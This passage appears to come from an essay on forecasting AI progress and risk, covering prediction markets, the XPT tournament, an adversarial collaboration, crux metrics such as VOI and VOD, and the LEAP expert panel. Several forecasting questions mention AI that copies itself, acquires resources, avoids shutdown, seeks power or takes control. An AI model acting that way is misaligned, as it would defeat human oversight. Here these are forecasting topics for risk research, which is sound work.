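| The executive tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Left open |

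In the first case, a former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress in January 2026, within six months of leaving active duty. The median Metaculus forecast was still 7% when the question resolved. A few forecasters may have known about the filing, but a few forecasts of 99% barely move a median, and entrants had little reason to tell their rivals. In another case, Preseen and FutureSearch cited past mergers that led Metaculus to annul a question because its criteria misdescribed how regulators approve mergers and required information that wasn't public.

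Preseen gave 100% on a question that had already been settled and 98% on one where Bright Line Watch judged the evidence insufficient. Reviewers could not have told these cases apart from the probabilities alone, but the rationales cited events that they could check against the rules. The rationales also explained much of the disagreement between human and AI forecasts for 2025–2026, when many of the largest gaps came from different readings of what counted. The correlation between Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for that period, compared with 0.88 for 2027–2028, when no event could have happened yet.

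Written reasons can also reveal mistakes that a number alone doesn't show. Bright Line Watch asked experts and two of the AI systems to assume that an event had occurred and estimate what would follow. One FutureSearch rationale showed that the system had failed to make the assumption. Some experts may have made the same mistake, but nobody can check because the researchers, to save time, didn't ask them for rationales.

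Longer rationales weren't clearly better. Preseen's averaged 1,513 words, compared with 404 for FutureSearch and 220 for Mantic, but Preseen also produced the 98% that Bright Line Watch didn't accept. Short rationales had problems too. Mantic never mentioned the candidate in its rationale on the military question. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes all the rationales in a searchable archive, with the date of each forecast, and keeps the resolved and annulled questions. The questions are about politics, but the same format would let readers check AI forecasts on other subjects years later.

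### Is a price enough?

Many supporters of prediction markets would say traders have no duty to explain themselves. A trader who is wrong loses money, while someone who writes a bad comment usually loses nothing. Requiring explanations would also drive away people whose evidence is confidential or who can't put their judgment into words. The randomised comparisons give this view some support, since team polls, whose members could share reasons, had no clear advantage over well-designed markets. A reader who only needs a probability can reasonably use the price from a busy market on a question that will resolve soon.

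In 2024 the company FutureSearch argued instead that forecasters' reasons and models are often worth more than their final numbers. It had a commercial interest in the claim, because it was building a forecasting product around written reasons and models. Part of its argument was that tournament entrants who face 30 or more questions do best to spend a little time on each and avoid big mistakes, so few of them investigate any question deeply. It also pointed out that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on AI questions (0.182) than overall (0.11), and argued that reasoning matters more when accuracy is poor. The gap may only mean that AI questions are harder, but a forecast about AI would still deserve less trust on its own.

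FutureSearch wants forecasters to list their key facts with links to the original sources, and to build simple models whose numbers readers can change. In the earlier FrontierMath example, the forecast of 23% came from multiplying a 48% chance that a model would be capable enough by a 48% chance that the test would be repaired. Anyone with that breakdown could have raised the forecast to 48% as soon as Epoch AI repaired the test.

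While a market is open, traders make such updates themselves, perhaps better than the model's author would, but only for the exact question in the contract. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do research-level mathematics, whatever happens to the benchmark, needs the 48% estimate for model ability and can't get it from a price of 23 cents.

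## Tournaments that made forecasters argue about AI risk

Traders and tournament entrants usually hurt their own results when they persuade a rival. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which rewarded persuasion. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them AI specialists, forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, in some cases as far ahead as 2100.

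### Four months of argument

As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the two groups worked apart before they met:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and the members discussed the questions and forecast again.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate and forecasts.
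4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

Teams also wrote joint explanations of their forecasts. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, called for explanations that would change others' views "in the right direction". According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament offered incentives for both accurate forecasts and rationales that made others' forecasts more accurate.

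The score that Karger and colleagues had proposed for explanations can be calculated only once the outcome is known, so for questions about 2100 the organisers relied on reciprocal scoring, which compares forecasts with other skilled forecasters' answers. Participants therefore had the least incentive to persuade people of the truth on the questions at the centre of the AI risk debate.

By the end of the tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%. The organisers conclude in *Subjective-probability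 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months.

The exact figures may be somewhat unreliable. Karger says researchers don't yet know how to elicit very small probabilities. When the organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The format probably affects practised forecasters less, but nobody has measured by how much.

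### Why so little movement is puzzling

Moving from 0.38% to 3% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by about eight. Superforecasters who considered the experts honest and well informed should have raised their estimate part of the way just from hearing the experts' number. Experts who respected the superforecasters' records should have lowered theirs for the same reason. According to the agreement theorems, two ideal reasoners with the same prior can't knowingly keep disagreeing. So the participants either had different priors, distrusted each other's judgment, or weren't reasoning ideally.

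Karger and colleagues favour the last of these explanations. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on long-run questions because they didn't risk being embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

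The first of those findings is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability would forecast the same way. Misjudging other people's forecasts is harder to explain without bias. But both findings concern the worried participants, so they don't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts either.

A simpler explanation is that people didn't engage enough. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also answering a dozen other questions. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some participants recalled that they were putting in less effort by the time the two groups met, and that comment threads were a poor place to work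 through a complicated disagreement.

The groups may also have differed from the start in ways that argument couldn't change. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and the effective altruism movement takes existential risk seriously. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry have more reason to learn them.

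### The first outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the groups. Both had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

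| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is evidence that the experts understood the pace of AI progress better, though weaker evidence than four independent tests would have given.

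The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, against forecasts of 0.60 and 0.32 million. On both AI and climate, the specialists expected more progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate.

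Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public but did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. That accuracy measure combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so it could hide a relationship between accuracy on the AI questions and worry about AI. The group that forecast AI progress better was also more worried about AI, but with only two groups, that could easily be a coincidence.

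Even a clear correlation would have left the main question open. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

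### A smaller group with more time

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a follow-up with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls it an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents try to work out why they disagree. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists suggested the members of the "concerned" group. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts.

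| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI exceeds humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
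| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that, for a million years, keeps the population below one million or annual world output below $1 trillion. "Severe harm" also included the loss of half the population or a collapse in human wellbeing.

Argument doesn't explain all of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

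Participants in adversarial collaborations often hold firm to their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed researchers who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Those researchers often had new experiments to examine together, while the AI group mostly had arguments.

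### How to measure a crux

The participants' main task was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely the event was and what probability they would give to catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't. The organisers then ranked the questions by two measures.

Value of information (VOI) is the amount of uncertainty that one person expects to lose by learning the answer. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, give the formula as

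VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the current forecast on the main question, q is the chance that the crux event happens, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts on the main question if the event does or doesn't happen, respectively. H is entropy, this time in bits, so a forecast of 50% has an entropy of 1.

Suppose Nora puts the main risk at 10%. She gives a crux a 20% chance of happening, and would move to 30% if it did and 5% if it didn't. Her numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The entropy of her forecast is 0.469 bits now, and would be 0.881 at 30% and 0.286 at 5%. Her expected entropy once the crux resolves is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405 bits, so the crux is worth 0.469 − 0.405 = 0.064 bits to her.

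Learning whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.469 bits of Nora's uncertainty, so the crux is worth about 14% of the maximum. We can use this percentage to compare people whose forecasts are very different.

VOI depends on how likely the crux is and how much it would matter. An event that would terrify Nora but has a one-in-a-million chance of happening has almost no VOI for her, because she will almost certainly learn only that it didn't happen. According to Dai and colleagues, this is why the institute preferred VOI to measures based on likelihood ratios, which don't account for the crux's probability.

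Value of discrimination (VOD) concerns two people, and measures how much the answer would change the distance between them on average. Suppose Sam is more sceptical than Nora:

| | Nora | Sam | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast now | 10% | 1% | 9.0 |
| Chance of the crux | 20% | 10% | |
| Forecast if it happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |
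| VOI, as a share of the maximum | 14% | 11% | |

Calculating the expected future gap requires a single probability for the crux. With 15%, the midpoint of their two estimates, the expected gap is 0.15 × 24.5 + 0.85 × 4.5 = 7.5 points. The crux would therefore close 1.5 of the 9 points, or about 17% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues call a crux that would narrow the gap, as this one would, a convergent crux, and one that would widen it a divergent crux.

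Most of the convergence comes from Nora and Sam disagreeing about how likely the crux is. If Sam gave it a 20% chance, as Nora does, his main forecast would have to be 1.5% to be consistent. The gap between them would then be 8.5 points today and, on average, 0.2 × 24.5 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 8.5 points after the crux is resolved. Two people who agree on how likely a crux is can't expect its answer to narrow the percentage-point gap between their forecasts. A question can therefore be very informative to both people without bringing them closer on average.

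### What the cruxes explained

One of the best convergent cruxes was whether a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would find before 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

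Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this event about a 1% chance, and would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. By the same consistency rule, they would lower their forecast only to about 0.09% if it didn't. The event would alarm them, but they didn't expect to learn much from waiting for it. The concerned group thought it more likely, so several years without it would reassure them.

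The two groups otherwise had mostly different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The concerned group would also change its forecasts if major powers went to war, which might accelerate investment in AI. Economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weak cruxes.

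One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own members would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants expected their peers to change their minds only if surprising evidence appeared. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

The low figure of 5% is consistent with how VOD is calculated, because a crux can close the gap only if the two sides expect different answers. It also suggests that they disagree mainly about later events. Both groups thought very capable AI would probably arrive by 2100, but the sceptics expected it to take several more centuries to displace humans. Some thought a "long tail" of tasks would still need people, or that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones.

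The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

### Conditional trees

The institute also tried to find better cruxes by interviewing experts. A conditional tree is a simplified map of how someone's forecast depends on a sequence of events. The first question might be about 2030, the next about 2050 assuming an answer to the first, and so on. Each path through the tree ends with a probability of extinction, and three yes-or-no questions give eight paths.

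For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming an earlier event in the tree, and that would greatly change that person's estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions with exact resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then supplied the probabilities needed to calculate the value of information (VOI).

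The researchers compared 13 of these questions with the ten AI questions that had drawn the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). These are some of the scores:

| Question | Source | Share of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
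| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or internet access, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platform | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a famous long-term Turing test bet | Platform | 0.27% |

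People had written the platform questions because the events were interesting in themselves, not to predict extinction. The result therefore shows that questions become more informative when people try to make them informative, but it doesn't show that long interviews are needed. The study had no comparison group that spent, say, an afternoon writing questions with the same aim. The ratings also came from eight sceptics making quick guesses about tiny probabilities.

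McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is laborious and suggest that language models could do some of the work. Dai and colleagues tested whether models can think of good cruxes. Eight models each proposed a crux for 293 Polymarket questions, and the score depended on how far the market price moved between the day before the crux resolved and the day after. The best three, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. An advantage of this test is that it measures actual changes of opinion, whereas the institute's VOI scores rely on people predicting how they would react.

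### Objections and replies

The institute offered the adversarial collaboration partly as a reply to the complaint about low engagement. Karger doubts that more time would have helped, and asked whether anyone thinks the participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours. No evidence suggests they would have, but the median member of the concerned group spent only 31 hours on the project, so it tested the effect of engagement less strongly in that group than in the other.

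Rosenberg and colleagues also report that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's account of its own position, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This point reverses the usual picture, in which doom requires a long chain of events, so the sceptics may have missed the argument most relevant to their doubts about long chains of reasoning.

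Another commenter took the sceptics' firmness as a sign that the arguments for AI risk are weak, since capable forecasters had studied them for weeks without being convinced. A participant replied that the organisers had picked these people because they were sceptical, so their views were little evidence of what superforecasters in general think. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group thought their firmness was still some evidence, because sceptics who found holes in their early thinking could have raised their forecasts by a few points. That seems right, but it is much weaker evidence than a random sample would have given.

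The definition of catastrophe drew the most detailed objection. A commenter estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. AI systems might take control permanently while the economy boomed and many people survived, and the study would not count that as a catastrophe. The organisers answered that their advisers concerned about AI risk had thought the definition covered enough of it, and that they had struggled to write workable criteria for a takeover. They had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the gap remained wide, at 32% against 1%. This shows that the disagreement isn't only about extinction, but the question doesn't cover a takeover in which few people die.

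### What a later reader can use

These projects recorded much more than a market price does. The XPT participants exchanged millions of words, and the reports set out the main arguments on each side. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised forecasts from the adversarial collaboration, with the code for analysing them. Anyone can look up what a sceptic said would change their mind, and check in 2030 whether it did. A single average of 0.12% and 20% would have hidden the disagreement, which is itself a useful finding because it persisted across two formats and despite a large increase in effort.

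The projects didn't produce a quantitative model that both sides could use. Participants reacted to one crux at a time, and the organisers say they don't know how the cruxes are related. Because the cruxes may provide some of the same evidence, readers can't tell from the published forecasts how much someone would change their view if two of the events both happened.

The closest thing to a shared model is the experts' combined tree in *Conditional Trees*. But the experts had answered different sets of questions, so the researchers built the tree by multiplying the group's average forecast of 17% by the average effect of each event. The tree doesn't describe any actual expert's beliefs, and the sceptics didn't contribute to it.

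The adversarial collaboration also ended without a statement signed by both groups. The organisers wrote the account of where the sides agreed and differed. A joint text might have been possible on some points, since many sceptics considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high, and one thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response. But the organisers paid for forecasts and cruxes, and nobody had the job of drafting a common position.

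## Expert panels on AI progress: what their written reasons show

In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, each person fills in a survey alone, with no teams or debate, and writes a reason for each forecast. Murphy and colleagues say they left out deliberation partly because it had generally failed to resolve disagreements in the institute's persuasion tournament.

Panelists don't discuss their reasons before they forecast, so an expert with unusual evidence can't change anyone else's forecast. The headline figure is usually a median of the forecasts that doesn't take the written reasons into account, and the reasons are there for later readers.

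### Who answers and what they earn

The 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys in 2025 included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 1,400 members of the public also took part. The institute invited experts whom policymakers might consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while people from leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences barely changed the results.

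Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and resolution criteria. Some ask for a probability. Others ask for a median and a range, where the panelist thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below the range and a 25% chance of falling above it. The themes change each month. One survey, introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving all panelists the same background material may make their forecasts more alike.

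Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000, with extra prizes for accuracy and for the best rationales. Human and language model judges score the rationales, and the institute keeps the criteria secret so that panelists can't write to please the judges. The secrecy is sensible because language model judges easily reward polish, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the prizes encourage.

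The first survey had ten prizes of $200, and panelists were told that they could probably win one by naming an important limitation of AI that few others mentioned but many would accept on reflection. A rationale is valuable for a similar reason in the *Tell Me Why* model, where the useful evidence is whatever the other forecasters don't have.

Expert rationales averaged 92 words, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words in total, mostly from the public. For each question, the institute compares the arguments of people with high and low forecasts and publishes a summary with quotations. The summaries attribute arguments to "many" or "a few" people without counting them, so readers can't tell exactly how common each argument is. In November 2025 the institute was still exploring how to publish a selection of rationales while protecting the writers' privacy.

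### Disagreement and doubt

A median shows neither how much experts disagree with each other nor how unsure each expert is. To compare the two, Murphy and colleagues fit a probability curve to each expert's range and mix all the curves into one. They then split the variance of the mixture, which is the average squared distance from its mean, into a part due to individual uncertainty and a part due to disagreement.

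Suppose Ana thinks a benchmark score will be either 20% or 40%, with equal chances, and Ben thinks it will be either 40% or 60%:

| | Equally likely scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20, 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Ben | 40, 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Mixture | 20, 40, 40, 60 | 40 | 200 |

Individual uncertainty contributes 100, the average of Ana's and Ben's own variances. Disagreement contributes the other 100, because each person's mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 40, and 10 squared is 100.

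The split among LEAP's experts was also close to even. Across the questions that asked for ranges, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. Even if the experts settled every disagreement, a lot of uncertainty would remain. If Ana and Ben agreed on a mean of 40 but each stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) would fall only from 14 points to 10.

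Disagreement accounts for a larger share of the variance in forecasts for later years on some questions and a smaller share on others. For the share of US work hours done with help from generative AI, disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. For the share of new drug sales from drugs discovered with AI, it accounted for 59% in forecasts for 2030 and 52% for 2040.

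These percentages don't explain why experts disagree, and the experts' professions evidently explain little of it. Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of expert groups 408 times and found significant differences in 32 comparisons (7.8%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences.

### What the reasons add to a median

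In the second survey, experts forecast what share of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median was 25%, but a quarter of experts said 10% or less and another quarter said 50% or more. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises their reasons. Experts with high forecasts expected AI to speed up design and testing, and noted that early AI drugs had done unusually well in Phase I, the first stage of human trials. Experts with low forecasts noted that approval usually takes more than ten years, and that the early AI drugs had fallen back to average results in Phase II. Later trial results are therefore a better guide to which side is right than the number of AI drugs entering Phase I.

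The rationales also show that forecasters interpreted the question differently. Most of those with high forecasts used a broad definition of "AI-discovered", while those with low forecasts tended to doubt that narrow tools and older statistical methods would qualify. Part of the gap between 10% and 50% therefore reflects a disagreement about the definition that no trial result would resolve.

The median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030. People with high forecasts cited the enormous sums companies were committing to data centres. People with low forecasts cited permits, transmission lines and the poor finances of AI companies. Many of them also noted that the question was about AI's share of electricity use, so growing demand from electric cars could hold the percentage down even if AI's consumption rose sharply. A grid planner who saw only a low percentage might wrongly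 conclude that little new capacity was needed.

### The same forecast for opposite reasons

The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues warn that this gap doesn't measure the effect of AI, because experts may expect slower growth for other reasons. The rationales help a little. Some experts argued that new technology has created new kinds of office work in the past, while others argued that language models are well suited to the tasks office workers do. But a short rationale rarely shows how much weight its writer gave to each step.

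A 2026 study of economists and AI experts turned some of those steps into separate questions. It asked how AI capabilities would progress, and then what would happen to economic growth, productivity, employment and inequality if that progress occurred. An example with invented numbers shows the advantage:

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if it happens | Growth if it doesn't | Overall forecast |
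|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 8% | 2% | 2.6% |
| Ben | 60% | 3% | 2% | 2.6% |

Ana doubts that AI will progress quickly but thinks rapid progress would transform the economy. Ben expects rapid progress but thinks it would hardly matter. Their overall forecasts are identical, yet news of a breakthrough should raise Ana's by several points and Ben's by less than half a point. Asking separately about the chance of rapid progress and its likely effect captures this difference more reliably than free text, and the answers are easier to combine. The study's organisers still need Ben's written rationale to learn why he thinks rapid progress would matter so little.

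### What changed by spring 2026

Wave 8 of LEAP ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and repeated a question from the first survey, about nine months earlier. Panelists estimate how likely AI is to reach each level of a scale by 2040. The scale, devised by the writer Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

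In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average expected level among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of these experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

The average changed little, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. In 2025, people who expected a large impact argued that AI would accelerate its own improvement, while those who expected a small one cited regulation, physical bottlenecks and the tendency of fast growth to level off. An average can't show which of these arguments gained support. Because LEAP asks the same people again, the institute could compare what each person wrote in the two waves, which would be more informative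 than summarizing each wave separately.

Another pair of Wave 8 forecasts is hard to interpret without the experts' reasons. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the longest software task, measured in hours of human expert work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon in April was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but gave only an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. These medians imply that the horizon would more than double in about eight months and then take three or four years to do so again.

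Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their two answers. In the first wave, one expert who expected rapid progress argued that METR's results implied a fourfold to tenfold improvement every year. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 would reach 8 hours by summer 2027. The first of the panel's two forecasts already looks too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

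### Two Millennium Prize Problems in one autumn

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by August and September 2025, when LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

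AI solved one about a year later. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof, produced by an internal AI system, that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his website that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the company's model Claude (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof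 the next day.

If LEAP's question resolves Yes, the median forecast for 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor, and the one for 2040 will get 0.16. The 60% that drew most attention was therefore much better than the 10% beneath it. A single event can't show that the experts were badly calibrated, since things with a 10% chance do happen. It is a better test of their reasons, because many of them made claims that a reader can now check:

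| Reason given in 2025 | Forecasts it supported | How it held up |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's chief executive says the company is close to solving a problem | High | Right problem, nearly the right date, wrong company |
| Computers can verify mathematics | High | Lean checked both proofs |
| The Riemann hypothesis suits a mix of human framing and machine work | High | Close to Alpöge's account |
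| Mathematicians have solved only one problem in 25 years | Low | AI helped to solve two in under three months |
| Language models can't produce deep new ideas | Low | Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion |
| Companies have little financial reason to try | Low | OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing |
| The prize rules require a wait of at least two years | Low | Still true, but it delays the prize, not the proof |

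People with high forecasts most often gave an argument about Google DeepMind. In January 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had predicted a solution to an unnamed Millennium problem within a year or a year and a half, and a newspaper later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* (2025) reported significant progress by a team that included Google DeepMind researchers. But OpenAI solved the problem first, using a different method. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes as many as 10,000 AI agents working at once for about 88 hours. Anyone who raised their forecast because of Hassabis's claim therefore scored better, even though their reason was partly wrong.

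The comment on the Riemann hypothesis has held up better. One expert compared the problem to the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved by framing it so that a computer could check a huge number of cases. Alpöge says he guided the search himself and Claude contributed a key idea late on. The result is also very hard for people to read: Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Still, experts offered dozens of arguments, so a few were bound to look prescient afterwards.

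One mathematician who gave a low forecast wrote that the current generation of AI couldn't do this kind of creative work. That may well have been true in 2025, but the mathematician was wrong to treat it as a guide to what later models could do. Several experts made the same mistake when they argued that progress would require entirely new kinds of AI system, but Claude is still a large language model.

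People with low forecasts also tended to read "substantially assist" more strictly. One pointed out that the criteria required a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof shows why this is hard to judge. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year working with Alpöge on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on their sessions, and says he got no answer. OpenAI replied publicly that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

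### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's most widely quoted result in 2025 was originally misreported. The first survey set out three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI can write prize-winning novels and compress years of research into days, weeks or months. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the "slow" one. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

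A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out in November 2025 that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might give that candidate a 90% chance of winning. Two panelists could likewise both answer 23% while believing quite different things:

| | What they believe about the 2030 vote | Expected share for "rapid" | Chance that "rapid" wins a majority |
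|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 23% will certainly choose "rapid" | 23% | 0% |
| Ben | A 23% chance that everyone chooses it, otherwise nobody does | 23% | 23% |

One of the paper's authors at first defended the wording, arguing that scoring people against a panel's later judgment is an established way to handle questions with no clear outcome. That justifies asking the question, but the answers still aren't probabilities, and they come close only if the panel will be nearly unanimous, as Ben expects. A split vote seems more likely, because each scenario combines software, science, novels, cars and household robots, which may progress at very different speeds.

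The institute corrected the report in early December, after another forum user, titotal, raised the problem. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute also corrected its announcement. Copies of the first version still circulate.

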